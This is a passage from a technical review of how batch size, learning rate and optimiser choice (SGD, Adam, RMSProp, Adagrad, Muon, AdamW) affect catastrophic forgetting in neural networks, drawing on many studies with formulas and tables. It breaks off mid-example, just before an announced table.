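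This argument applies to training on the old task, where a flatter minimum protects against later changes. On the new task, the same noise could do damage. In a direction where the new loss is flat, nothing pulls the weights back, so their squared distance from the old minimum grows with the accumulated noise. If the old loss has curvature $\lambda$ in that direction, the expected forgetting is

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda\,K\,\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}$$

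In the case with 10,000 examples, this would be 64 times as large at batch 16 as at batch 128. The real difference is probably smaller, because the noise tends to be weak where the new loss is flat. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) derives explicit bounds on forgetting for two-layer networks, but only for updates that use the whole dataset, and leaves the effect of mini-batch noise to future work.

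A small batch might therefore reduce forgetting when training on the old task and increase it when training on the new one.

### Larger batches and steadier predictions

Sanati and colleagues found that larger batches reduce forgetting, but they define forgetting in an unusual way. They train a model on labels it generated itself. These labels contain nothing the model does not already predict, so if its average predictions change, it must have lost information.

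To measure this at some point in training, they make 1,000 copies of the model. Each copy samples labels from its own predictions on held-out inputs and trains on them for $k$ updates, with $k$ up to 40. They then average the predictions of all the copies and compare them with the original predictions:

$$\Gamma_k(t)=D\big(q_t\,\Vert\,\bar q_{t,k}\big)$$

Here $q_t$ is the model's predictions at time $t$, $\bar q_{t,k}$ is the average of the copies' predictions after $k$ updates, and $D$ measures the difference between them. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 70 per cent chance of showing a cat. Its copies will label the picture "cat" about 70 per cent of the time, and individual copies may become more or less confident. If their average is still 70 per cent, the model has forgotten nothing about this picture, but a fall to 60 per cent counts as forgetting. Sanati and colleagues prove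 that exact Bayesian updating always scores zero, although it still changes the model's beliefs when real data arrive.

One experiment varied the batch size for a network with one hidden layer that learned a noisy sine curve from 40 points. The listed settings are Adam, a learning rate of 0.1 and 30 epochs. Small batches made the predictions fluctuate strongly and increased forgetting. Larger batches reduced forgetting and made the training loss fall faster. The benefit levelled off at a batch size of about 10 according to one description of the results, but close to the full 40 points according to another.

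Thirty epochs make 1,200 updates with batches of one example but only 30 with one full-dataset batch. However, the measure uses the same number of simulated updates for every batch size, so it mostly reflects the effect of noise, not extra steps. The dataset also stays the same, so no new task replaces an old one. The learning rate is 1,000 times the highest that Joshi and colleagues used for fine-tuning, which makes noisy updates far more disruptive.

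Marek and colleagues have some evidence about noise in a more realistic setting. They replayed text that a model had generated itself, and compared ordinary next-token training on it with a penalty on changes to the predicted probabilities. Both have the same gradient on average, but next-token training is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only correct answer. The penalty prevented forgetting better, though only slightly in their model with 205 million weights. They attribute the difference to the noise combined with a small batch size.

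### Fine-tuning for a fixed number of epochs

Joshi and colleagues tested batches of 16, 32 and 64 at seven learning rates, always for two epochs. The chemistry task has 2,674 training examples, so a run makes about 334 updates at batch 16 and 84 at batch 64. Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, batch 16 generally improved performance on the new task at least as much as the larger batches did and caused no extra forgetting. Above that rate, the effect of batch size varied between tasks and training methods.

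They attribute the better gains to the larger number of updates. Since the small-batch runs learned at least as much as the others, their good retention doesn't come from learning less. A comparison at equal new-task performance would probably favour small batches slightly more.

Their combined rule also selected small batches. Across three tasks, two training methods and two model sizes, 10 of the 12 selected runs used batch 16 and the other two used batch 32. Batch 16 was the smallest they tested, so the best value could be lower. However, these selections depend on gain as well as retention, and the extra updates from smaller batches could alone explain them.

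A large batch can leave a model undertrained even in long runs. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares models pretrained on identical text with batches of 60 and 240. The larger batch gave a quarter as many updates and a perplexity of 22.86 instead of 18.71 (lower means better text prediction). Large batches also did worse in preliminary runs for *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), so the final batch size was 64.

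A network that is undertrained on a new task may appear to have forgotten little. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) shows this in simulated electrical circuits that learn two tasks in turn. Training for more steps on the second task greatly improved performance on it but caused much more forgetting of the first. Larger circuits seemed to forget less under a fixed number of steps, largely because they had not finished learning the second task.

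*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) tests a method for deliberately making an image model forget chosen training examples. The method tended to work better with smaller batches, probably because each epoch then contained more updates. This is weaker evidence about accidental forgetting, since every update in the method is meant to make the model forget those examples.

### How long a network depends on its starting weights

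In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied how a network's random starting weights affect it after training. They trained ResNet-9 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 25 different scales for the starting weights. If test accuracy after training varied widely between these scales, the network still depended on its starting weights.

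The main experiments held the learning rate schedule and the number of epochs (300) fixed. With SGD at an initial rate of 0.001, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scales was 22.8 points at batch 16, 26.5 at batch 128 and 25.7 at batch 256. With Adam the gap was much smaller, but it rose from 1.6 points at batch 16 to 5.3 at batch 256. Training with large batches therefore erased the effect of the starting point more slowly, though the difference was modest under SGD at this low learning rate.

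Das and colleagues explain the SGD results with a measure of accumulated noise,

$$\mathcal T=\frac1B\sum_{k}\eta_k^2$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. For a fixed number of epochs, the number of steps is proportional to $1/B$, so $\mathcal T$ falls with the square of the batch size. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points at three learning rates, followed by $\mathcal T$, calculated without the learning rate decay.

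| Initial learning rate | Batch 16 | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22.8 / 0.05 | 26.5 / 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 9.7 / 4.7 | 23.8 / 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 / 470 | 8.1 / 7.3 |

Runs with similar $\mathcal T$ have similar gaps. Batch 128 at a learning rate of 0.1 is close to batch 16 at 0.01, and batch 128 at 0.01 is close to batch 16 at 0.001. Making the batch eight times larger thus had almost the same effect as lowering the learning rate by a factor of about eight to ten, as the ratio $\eta/B$ would suggest. Longer training was a poor substitute for a higher ratio. Extending the run with batch 128 and a rate of 0.001 to 5,000 epochs raised $\mathcal T$ only to about 0.012, and the gap stayed at around 26 points.

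Random starting weights contain no knowledge worth keeping, and networks that lost the influence of these weights usually performed better. Pretrained weights do contain useful knowledge, and if the result carries over to them, a large batch should preserve more of them than a small one over the same number of epochs at the same learning rate.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) comes closest to separating the effects of batch size and learning rate. It trains language models to produce the web address a user wants for a search query. In the batch-size experiments, the models saw the same query-address pairs in the same order, with batches between half and four times the original size. The learning rate either stayed the same or changed in proportion to batch size.

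The paper relates how well a model remembers a pair to the sum of the learning rate over all updates since the model first saw that pair. At a rate of $3.5\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 updates add 0.035 to this sum. The paper compares earlier pairs, whose sum is about 0.2, with later pairs, whose sum is only 0.03 to 0.04. When the learning rate scaled with the batch size, a model with 0.6 billion weights retained 67 to 72 per cent as much of what it had learned from the earlier pairs as from the later ones, whatever the batch size. A model with 4 billion weights retained 65 to 66 per cent as much at both batch sizes tested.

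This suggests that forgetting depends on the summed learning rate, and that batch size affects it mainly by changing the number of updates. A longer training run supports this. Its learning rate was falling towards the end, and pairs followed by about 5,900 updates at these lower rates were retained as well as pairs seen later. *Octen-WebGR* attributes the pattern to Adam, whose updates are roughly the same size at every batch size.

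The models also learned more with larger batches when the learning rate was scaled with batch size. Doubling the batch raised the larger model's accuracy on the trained pairs from 37.9 to 43.5 per cent, and quadrupling it raised the smaller model's from 20.5 to 22.9. When the learning rate was unchanged, larger batches gave lower accuracy than the original batch size. Both results fit the $\sqrt B$ estimate for Adam. Doubling the batch halves the number of updates, but each moves the model about 1.4 times as far in the average direction, so the total movement in that direction falls by about 30 per cent. If the learning rate is doubled too, the total rises by about 40 per cent instead.

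### Do the results conflict?

Sanati and colleagues and Das and colleagues found that larger batches preserve more of what a model learned earlier. Joshi and colleagues found no benefit below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began. Das and Joshi both held the number of epochs fixed, so the number of epochs alone cannot explain the disagreement.

The learning rate and the length of training explain more. In the experiments on starting weights, the gap between batches of 16 and 128 differed by only 3.7 points at the lowest rate, but by 14.1 points at the middle rate. At a low enough rate, neither batch size disturbs the starting point much. Fine-tuning runs of a few hundred updates at rates around $10^{-5}$ are far gentler than 300 epochs on images, which take more than 90,000 updates at batch 128. Extra updates may therefore help the new task before they do noticeable damage.

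The studies also use different measures. Sanati and colleagues detect any change in predicted probabilities, while Joshi and colleagues count correct answers. Small batches might have caused some forgetting in the fine-tuned models that was too slight to change the number of correct answers.

None of these experiments compares batch sizes at equal performance on a new task. Marek and colleagues trained every model to the same loss in Spanish, but they varied the learning rate and kept the batch size at 256. Repeating their experiment with several batch sizes, at both fixed and scaled learning rates, would test the effect of batch size much better than any existing experiment.

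### How far batch size can be separated from the learning rate

For plain SGD with small steps, the effects of batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$ are hard to separate even in principle. Training depends mainly on the ratio $\eta/B$ and on the learning rate summed over all steps, which is proportional to $\eta/B$ when the number of epochs is fixed. Doubling the batch size then has much the same effect as halving the learning rate.

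The fine-tuning results show that this equivalence can fail badly for large steps with an adaptive optimiser. In the ToolUse comparison, one run had five times the learning rate of the other, four times the batch size and a quarter as many updates. Its summed learning rate and its ratio of learning rate to batch size were therefore only 1.25 times as high, yet it forgot far more for almost the same gain.

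The contrast is even greater for Llama 8B trained on general knowledge. The aggressive run had a learning rate five times as high and batches eight times as large, so its summed rate was 37.5 per cent lower than the gentler run's, yet only the aggressive run caused forgetting.

The size of each step must therefore matter as well as the sum of the steps. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that high learning rates cause most of their feature drift in the first steps of fine-tuning. The models in *Octen-WebGR* had already learned the kind of task they were training on, which may be why the summed learning rate predicted forgetting so well there. The paper also measured how well the models remembered individual pairs, not how much general language ability they kept.

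These differences lead to opposite advice. *Octen-WebGR* recommends the largest batch that the hardware allows, with a proportionally higher learning rate, so that the model can learn more pairs shortly before training ends. Joshi and colleagues start their search from the smallest batch. For fine-tuning a general-purpose model, starting small is better supported, because a learning rate scaled up for a large batch can reach the range in which Joshi and colleagues' models forgot catastrophically.

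## Plain SGD against momentum, RMSProp and Adam

Ratcliff added momentum to a set of forgetting experiments in 1990 and saw only small differences, according to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021). That paper was the first formal comparison of how modern optimisers affect forgetting. It advises against Adam and recommends SGD without momentum wherever forgetting is likely. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued for SGD a year earlier, but they didn't measure forgetting under Adam. Adam's update rule gives reasons to expect more forgetting, but the experiments only partly support the advice.

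### Adam's equal-sized steps

If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.001 on the new task, plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves them by 0.1 and 0.0001. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so its first step at the same learning rate moves both weights by almost exactly 0.1.

The second weight hardly matters to the new task, but the old task may depend on it. Suppose the old loss is at its minimum, with a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 10 along the second. The quadratic estimate then gives a forgetting of

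$$\text{SGD: }\tfrac12(1\cdot0.1^2+10\cdot0.0001^2)\approx0.005,\qquad \text{Adam: }\tfrac12(1\cdot0.1^2+10\cdot0.1^2)=0.055$$

Both steps lower the new loss by about 0.1, but Adam causes 11 times as much forgetting. If the two curvatures are swapped, forgetting is 0.05 with SGD and 0.055 with Adam. Equal-sized steps therefore cause the most forgetting when the old task is sensitive to weights that the new task barely uses.

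A tiny gradient must also keep the same sign to move a weight far under Adam. If it does, Adam moves the weight by 100 times the learning rate in 100 steps. If the sign is random, most of the movement cancels and the weight typically ends up only about 10 times the learning rate from where it started.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that tiny gradients do keep their sign in the output layer of language models, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. When a model trains on Korean text, many English tokens never appear as the correct answer, so the loss pushes their probabilities slightly down at every position and nothing pushes them back up. Adam turns these small pushes into nearly full-sized steps.

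They tested this by changing $\varepsilon$, the small constant in Adam's divisor, for the output layer only. This constant multiplies each step by $\sqrt{\hat s}/(\sqrt{\hat s}+\varepsilon)$. For a weight with $\sqrt{\hat s}=10^{-7}$, the factor is 0.91 at the default of $10^{-8}$ but only 0.001 at $10^{-4}$. The higher value removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, while the models learned Korean about as well as before. In the eighth, the smallest model collapsed at its usual learning rate, and the change helped only at lower rates. In one model, two of six runs recovered little and also learned less. When the new data was English instructions, which leave few tokens unused, most of the forgetting came from other layers.

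The same division can undo methods that protect old knowledge by shrinking the gradient in directions that matter to earlier tasks. If such a method halves a weight's gradient, Adam's average of squared gradients soon falls, the divisor halves, and the step returns to its former size. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, measured this in a language model with 256 million weights, trained on eight kinds of text in turn. Forgetting was 12.6 on their scale without protection, 11.0 with it, and 9.1 when they computed the divisor from the original gradients and applied the protection only to the average gradient. The success of this repair depends on its settings. On a harder sequence, where the tasks' gradients overlapped more, a fixed-strength version forgot more than the unprotected model.

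A protective method may look weak under Adam but work well under SGD, which lacks the divisor that can cancel the protection in Adam.

### Averages left over from the previous task

Gradients have usually shrunk by the end of a task, and so has Adam's average of their squares. With the usual coefficient of 0.999, this average takes on the order of 1,000 steps to adjust, while the average of the gradients themselves, with a coefficient of 0.9, takes only about ten. When a new task brings larger gradients, Adam therefore divides the new average gradient by a denominator that still reflects the much smaller gradients of the old task.

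Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, calculated the effect for a gradient that stays constant for a long time and then becomes $k$ times as large. On the $n$-th step after the change, the weight moves by the learning rate times

$$u_n=\frac{\beta_1^{\,n}+k\,(1-\beta_1^{\,n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{\,n}+k^2(1-\beta_2^{\,n})}}$$

The values below use $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$.

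| Size of the jump, $k$ | First step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Very large | 3.2 | 6.6 |

If the old gradients had shrunk almost to zero, the first step on the new task is 3.2 times the learning rate, and this multiple is largest at the twelfth step. Over the first 100 steps, the weight travels about 4.7 times as far as it would with accurate averages. These large steps come early in fine-tuning, which is when Rofin and colleagues found that most feature drift happens.

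The smallest jump in the table is the one Ellis and colleagues observed in practice. They trained a game-playing network by reinforcement learning. The network repeatedly collected a batch of experience and trained on it, so the training objective changed abruptly with each new batch. After each change, the size of the gradient rose by about 29 per cent on average and soon fell again. Switching between unrelated tasks could produce a much larger jump than new experience from the same game did.

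A full reset sets both averages and Adam's step count to zero, so the first step on the new task is again about as large as the learning rate. Ellis and colleagues reset only the step count, which Adam uses to correct for averages that start at zero. After a very large jump in the gradient, the first step is still equal to the learning rate. If the gradient has not changed, the first step is only about a third of the learning rate, which works like a short warm-up.

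On ten Atari games, Ellis and colleagues' agents reached 65.7 per cent of human performance when only Adam's step count was reset, 28.8 per cent with ordinary Adam and 23.5 per cent with a full reset. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) had found that full resets often improved a similar agent. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they used different games and tuned each version separately. However, full resets also did worse than ordinary Adam when they repeated the test on the earlier paper's games.

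Outdated averages can also damage a network's ability to learn. In one experiment in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), a network learned random labels, which then changed to new random ones. Adam with default settings soon diverged, and most of the network's units stopped responding to their inputs. A larger $\varepsilon$ and a faster-moving average of squared gradients prevented this.

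These experiments show that Adam can take harmful steps after a change of objective. They measure game scores and the ability to learn new labels, not performance on an old task, so they don't show how much forgetting those steps cause or how much a reset would prevent.

### The 2021 comparison

Ashley and colleagues compared plain SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam on four tests. In the MNIST test, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned to tell ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then went through both tasks again. The network had four outputs and no information about which task it was on. It learned from one image at a time and moved to the next task once its running accuracy had been at least 90 per cent for five steps in a row. A second test repeated the MNIST test with Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

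This comparison is matched because the researchers trained with each optimiser to the same accuracy on the new task before testing performance on the old one.

The other two tests come from reinforcement learning. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, and in Acrobot a double pendulum swings itself upwards. A fixed rule controlled the movements, and the network only had to predict how many steps remained. Successive examples resemble each other, so the network can forget what it learned about one situation while it trains on another, even though neither test has a second task.

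They used four measures of forgetting. Retention is the accuracy on the first task just after the network has mastered the second. Relearning compares the number of steps the first task took originally with the number it took the second time, and a higher ratio is better. Activation overlap measures how far two inputs $a$ and $b$ activate the same hidden units:

$$s(a,b)=\frac1n\sum_i h_i(a)\,h_i(b)$$

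Pairwise interference is the change in the error $J$ on one example $a$ after a single update on another example $b$:

$$PI(\theta_t;a,b)=J(\theta_{t+1};a)-J(\theta_t;a)$$

Measuring retention and relearning requires two tasks, so these measures apply only to the image tests. The table ranks the optimisers from 1 (least forgetting) to 4 and marks ties with an equals sign.

| Measure | Test | SGD | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
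|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | MNIST | 2 | =3 | 1 | =3 |
| Relearning | MNIST | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Relearning | Fashion MNIST | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | MNIST | =1 | =1 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | Fashion MNIST | =1 | =1 | =3 | =3 |
| Activation overlap | Mountain Car | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | Acrobot | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairwise interference | MNIST | 1 | =3 | 2 | =3 |
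| Pairwise interference | Fashion MNIST | =1 | =3 | =1 | =3 |
| Pairwise interference | Mountain Car | 4 | =1 | 3 | =1 |
| Pairwise interference | Acrobot | 2 | 1 | =3 | =3 |

Plain SGD is in the top two in nine of the 11 rankings, momentum and RMSProp in six each, and Adam in one. Ashley and colleagues based their advice on this count. However, eight of the rankings come from activation overlap and pairwise interference, and neither measures how much of an old task a network has forgotten.

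The only retention ranking comes from MNIST, where RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser, retained far more than the other three. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy on the first task fell below 0.1 per cent with every optimiser, so no ranking was possible. Random guessing among four classes would give 25 per cent, so the networks had almost stopped choosing the old classes. A change in the output layer alone could cause this, even if the features still separated those classes.

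The relearning measure favours SGD partly because of how its ratio is calculated. The table gives the average number of steps taken to learn the first task and later to relearn it.

| Optimiser | MNIST | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 106 → 52 | 58 → 76 |
| Momentum | 136 → 155 | 107 → 205 |
| RMSProp | 60 → 49 | 36 → 81 |
| Adam | 83 → 136 | 60 → 153 |

On MNIST, RMSProp relearned the task in slightly fewer steps than SGD but ranks below it, because it had also learned the task faster the first time. The result for Adam is clearer, because it took much longer to relearn each first task after training on the second than to learn it from random weights.

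The measures also give conflicting evidence about what causes forgetting. On MNIST, RMSProp had the best retention despite having the second-highest activation overlap, which French had argued in 1991 causes forgetting. In Mountain Car, plain SGD had the worst pairwise interference, while Adam tied for the best. Ashley and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend that studies with separate tasks report at least retention and relearning.

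### Momentum and the averaging coefficient

Adam and SGD with momentum tied for the worst retention on MNIST. Both average past gradients, which RMSProp and plain SGD do not. Only Adam and RMSProp rescale each weight's update, and RMSProp had the best retention. In this test, momentum therefore looks more harmful than per-weight scaling.

Increasing momentum also appeared to increase forgetting. With momentum at 0.81, the networks took 122 steps to learn the first MNIST task and 107 to relearn it. At 0.99, they took 250 steps to learn it and 806 to relearn it. But Ashley and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed in this experiment. With a steady gradient, a momentum of $\mu$ multiplies the step by $1/(1-\mu)$, which is 5.3 at 0.81 and 100 at 0.99. The effective learning rate therefore rose about 19-fold, which could account for much of the extra forgetting.

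Networks trained with RMSProp retained less when its average of squared gradients discounted old gradients faster. On Fashion MNIST, they relearned the first task in 81 steps with a decay coefficient of 0.999 and in 188 steps with 0.81. Faster discounting should have helped if outdated averages were the main problem.

One possible explanation is that RMSProp in its usual form does not correct for its running average of squared gradients starting at zero. With a coefficient of 0.999 and a constant gradient, its first step is about 32 times the learning rate and its hundredth is about 3.2 times. The tasks took between about 25 and 375 steps, so RMSProp would have taken its largest steps on the first task and smaller ones later, much as Stable SGD does by design. With a coefficient of 0.81, the step size is nearly constant after the first few updates.

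Adagrad, an older adaptive optimiser, has the longest memory of past gradients. It divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of all that weight's past squared gradients, so a weight that had large gradients in earlier tasks takes smaller steps in later ones. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared Adagrad with Adam and plain SGD on sequences of MNIST tasks, without resetting the optimiser. Split MNIST has five tasks of two digits each, and Permuted MNIST has ten tasks. In the three settings tested, the network is told which task an image belongs to, uses the same outputs for every task without being told the task, or has to choose among all the classes it has seen. The values are final average accuracies in per cent.

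| Test | Adam | SGD | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, task known | 93.5 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Split, shared outputs | 55.2 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Split, all classes | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| Permuted, task known | 93.4 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Permuted, shared outputs | 74.1 | 84.6 | 92.0 |
| Permuted, all classes | 14.0 | 12.8 | 29.1 |

SGD did better than Adam in four of the six tests, but Adagrad matched or beat SGD in five, so per-weight scaling does not by itself increase forgetting. Hsu and colleagues suggest that Adagrad protects the weights that earlier tasks used often. Its steps also shrink overall as training continues. With a constant gradient, the 10,000th step is a hundredth the size of the first. Adagrad's advantage may therefore come mainly from a falling learning rate.

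### Forgetting the starting weights

Das and colleagues also compared optimisers in their study of random starting weights, all at an initial learning rate of 0.001. With a batch size of 128, test accuracy under plain SGD fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale of starting weights to 58.6 per cent at the largest, although every network fitted the training data almost perfectly. Accuracy varied by 26.5 points under SGD, but by only 4.0 to 4.7 points under Adam, AdamW and Muon. Adding momentum to SGD roughly halved the variation at a batch size of 16 but barely changed it at 128.

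Adam thus removed the influence of the starting point more readily than SGD at the same low learning rate. A rate of 0.001 is common for Adam but very low for SGD, so the comparison is weak evidence about well-tuned runs. Das and colleagues chose the low rate deliberately, then tested a standard SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images. With this recipe, the variation at batch size 128 fell to zero and test accuracy reached 94.2 per cent.

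Losing the influence of random starting weights is also different from forgetting a learned task. The experiment varied only the scale of the starting weights, which may have little effect on what a network computes. These networks used batch normalisation, so doubling all the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves its output almost unchanged. An optimiser could bring large and small weights to the same scale without changing any prediction. Conversely, a small move along a sharply curved direction of the loss can ruin an old task while leaving most of the starting weights in place.

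Plain SGD at a low learning rate may also keep a network closer to a trained starting point, but this experiment did not measure retention. Even when the network started from random weights, raising SGD's learning rate to 0.1 removed most of the dependence on the scale of those weights.

### Whether the learning rates were fair

A fair comparison needs a separate learning rate for each optimiser, chosen for both learning new tasks and retaining old ones. Hsu and colleagues did not tune the rates. They used 0.001 for Adam and 0.01 for SGD and Adagrad on Split MNIST, and a tenth of these values on Permuted MNIST. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size, so it may still have taken larger steps than SGD with a rate ten times lower. They report only final accuracy, so a lower score could come from weaker learning as well as from more forgetting.

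For the image tests, Ashley and colleagues tried the same 16 learning rates for each optimiser, from 1/8 down to about 0.000004, and chose the one that completed all four phases in the fewest steps. The last two phases repeat earlier tasks, so this criterion rewards quick relearning but does not directly reward retention. They found that the learning rate had a large effect on both. Since the fastest rate is often not the one that causes the least forgetting, their ranking compares forgetting among optimisers tuned for speed.

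Two later papers tuned the optimisers more carefully. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three Permuted MNIST tasks one after another, using separate settings for SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. Shampoo is an adaptive optimiser that rescales whole matrices of weights, so it partly accounts for how changes to different weights interact. Training on each task stopped when test error was lowest, and Shampoo had the best average over all three tasks at the end.

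In a second experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits in sequence. Networks trained with Adam kept high accuracy only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier ones. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference. This is the clearest sign that Adam's update rule, and not just too high a learning rate, causes some of its forgetting, although the experiment did not compare Adam with plain SGD.

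The other paper, *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), swept the learning rates of both SGD with momentum and Adam in a method that replays old knowledge. At their best learning rates, SGD with momentum scored 92.7 and 94.7 on the paper's two accuracy measures, and Adam scored 91.8 and 94.6. Both gaps are under one point, but replay limits forgetting under any optimiser, so it may hide a larger difference.

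There is therefore reasonably good evidence that plain SGD forgets less than Adam at common settings in small networks without replay. This does not hold for adaptive optimisers in general, since RMSProp, Adagrad and Shampoo each did better than SGD on old tasks in at least one direct test. Someone who wants to keep Adam could first try a larger $\varepsilon$ for the output layer or a lower learning rate. Each reduced forgetting in Han and colleagues' language models, but the lower rate also reduced learning of the new text. None of these studies shows whether resetting the step count between tasks reduces forgetting.

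## AdamW, Muon and SGD in language models

Most optimiser comparisons so far have used small networks trained from random weights with one optimiser throughout. People usually fine-tune a language model from weights that someone else trained, mostly with AdamW and more recently sometimes with Muon. The best optimiser for retention may therefore depend on which one was used to train those weights.

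### Using the pretraining optimiser again

To test this, Liu and colleagues pretrained two copies of GPT-2 small (about 123 million weights) on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned each copy with AdamW, Muon and SGD on mathematics, instructions and code. They measured forgetting by the loss on held-out web text and learning by the loss on held-out examples of the new task.

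For AdamW and Muon, they tried four or five learning rates per task and saved the model every 200 or 300 steps. They then plotted learning against forgetting for all the saved models and compared the optimisers by their frontiers, the outer edge of each optimiser's points.

On all three tasks, fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining gave the best frontier, meaning the least forgetting at a given new-task loss. This held for both the AdamW model and the Muon model, and Liu and colleagues call it optimiser–model consistency. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on the mathematics set MetaMathQA, and AdamW again gave the best frontier. They could not test the Muon case at this size because they found no suitable open model pretrained with Muon.

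SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more than the other two at the same new-task loss. This reverses the usual order in small networks, where plain SGD tended to forget less than Adam. However, the SGD in these experiments was not plain. It used momentum $M_t$ and rescaled the update of each layer to a fixed size:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-0.2\,\eta\sqrt{mn}\,\frac{M_t}{\lVert M_t\rVert_F}$$

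Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of rows and columns, and $\lVert M_t\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M_t$. The typical change per weight is always $0.2\,\eta$, however small the gradient. Muon's updates were scaled the same way, so the difference between the two optimisers comes mainly from the direction of their updates. Under plain SGD, the weights in layers with small gradients would hardly change. That might protect old knowledge, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

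### Why the verdict on LoRA changed

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, because each matrix LoRA adds is the product of two thin ones. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 12,288 numbers instead of about 590,000. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. They compared the two methods using the learning rate at which each learned best.

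Testing full fine-tuning at only one learning rate can make LoRA wrongly seem better at protecting old knowledge. As a hypothetical example, suppose full fine-tuning at its best learning rate gains 10 points on the new task and loses 6 on old ones, while LoRA gains 8 and loses 3. If full fine-tuning at a lower rate gains 8.5 and loses 2, it beats LoRA on both measures. Only a sweep over learning rates would reveal this.

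Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they compared whole frontiers. On GPT-2, they tried five learning rates for LoRA on mathematics and four for full fine-tuning, so a lack of attempts does not explain why LoRA did worse. Higher ranks, which restrict the update less, generally gave better frontiers.

In the Llama experiment, an effect of the learning rate could be mistaken for an effect of the method. At the rates that gave the best mathematics scores, LoRA with rank 64 forgot more than LoRA with rank 256, because rank 256 diverged at the highest rate and its selected run used a lower one. LoRA still needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, but these results give no reason to choose it for retention when full fine-tuning is feasible.

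### How an optimiser shapes the model

Liu and colleagues explain the matching rule by how each optimiser limits the size of its updates. Each step can be written as a choice of the update that lowers the loss fastest among all updates no larger than $R$:

$$W_{t+1}=\underset{\lVert W-W_t\rVert\le R}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \langle G_t,\,W-W_t\rangle$$

where $G_t$ is the gradient and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Optimisers differ in the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ that measures size. If it is the largest entry of the matrix, the best update moves every weight by $R$ in the direction opposite to its gradient. Liu and colleagues treat AdamW as a refined version of this rule. If it is the most by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, the best update is Muon's, with equal strength in all directions.

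Both norms belong to a family that compares a layer's output with its input:

$$\lVert A\rVert_{\alpha,\beta}=\max_{x\neq0}\frac{\lVert Ax\rVert_\beta}{\lVert x\rVert_\alpha}$$

For Muon, $\alpha=\beta=2$, so the norm measures both input and output by Euclidean length. For AdamW, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=\infty$, so it measures the input by the sum of its absolute values and the output by its largest absolute entry. Liu and colleagues argue that limiting the weights in such a norm also penalises the activations. Penalising the sum of absolute values tends to push many entries to zero, so AdamW should produce sparse inputs to each layer.

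To check this, they measured sparsity by dividing the sum of a layer's absolute activations by $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean length of the activation vector, where $d$ is the number of activations. The ratio is 1 if all activations are equally large and 0.1 if only one in 100 is active. After 4,000 pretraining steps, layer inputs were much sparser under AdamW than under Muon. They built two further optimisers from other norms in the family, and the inputs were again sparser when $\alpha$ was 1.

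The activations matter because they determine how much an update disturbs the old outputs. If $x$ is an activation on pretraining text and $\Delta W$ the total change to a layer, the output changes by $\Delta W x$. The theory approximates forgetting as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta W x\rVert_2^2$$

This is the quadratic estimate with the Hessian simplified until only the layer's inputs matter. It treats layers separately and supposes that pretraining has converged. Three more assumptions complete the argument:

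- The new task's loss falls in proportion to the update, which is reasonable only for small changes.
- The pretraining optimiser has made the activations small in its own norm, and the fine-tuning optimiser does the same for the changes in output.
- Updates and old activations are aligned, so a typical activation changes the output almost as much as the norms allow.

A two-by-two example shows how much depends on the last of these. Let the new gradient be

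$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

An AdamW-like update subtracts 2 from every weight, while a Muon-like update subtracts 3 from the two weights on the diagonal. To first order, both lower the loss on the new task by the same amount, 12. The table shows how much each update damages the old task.

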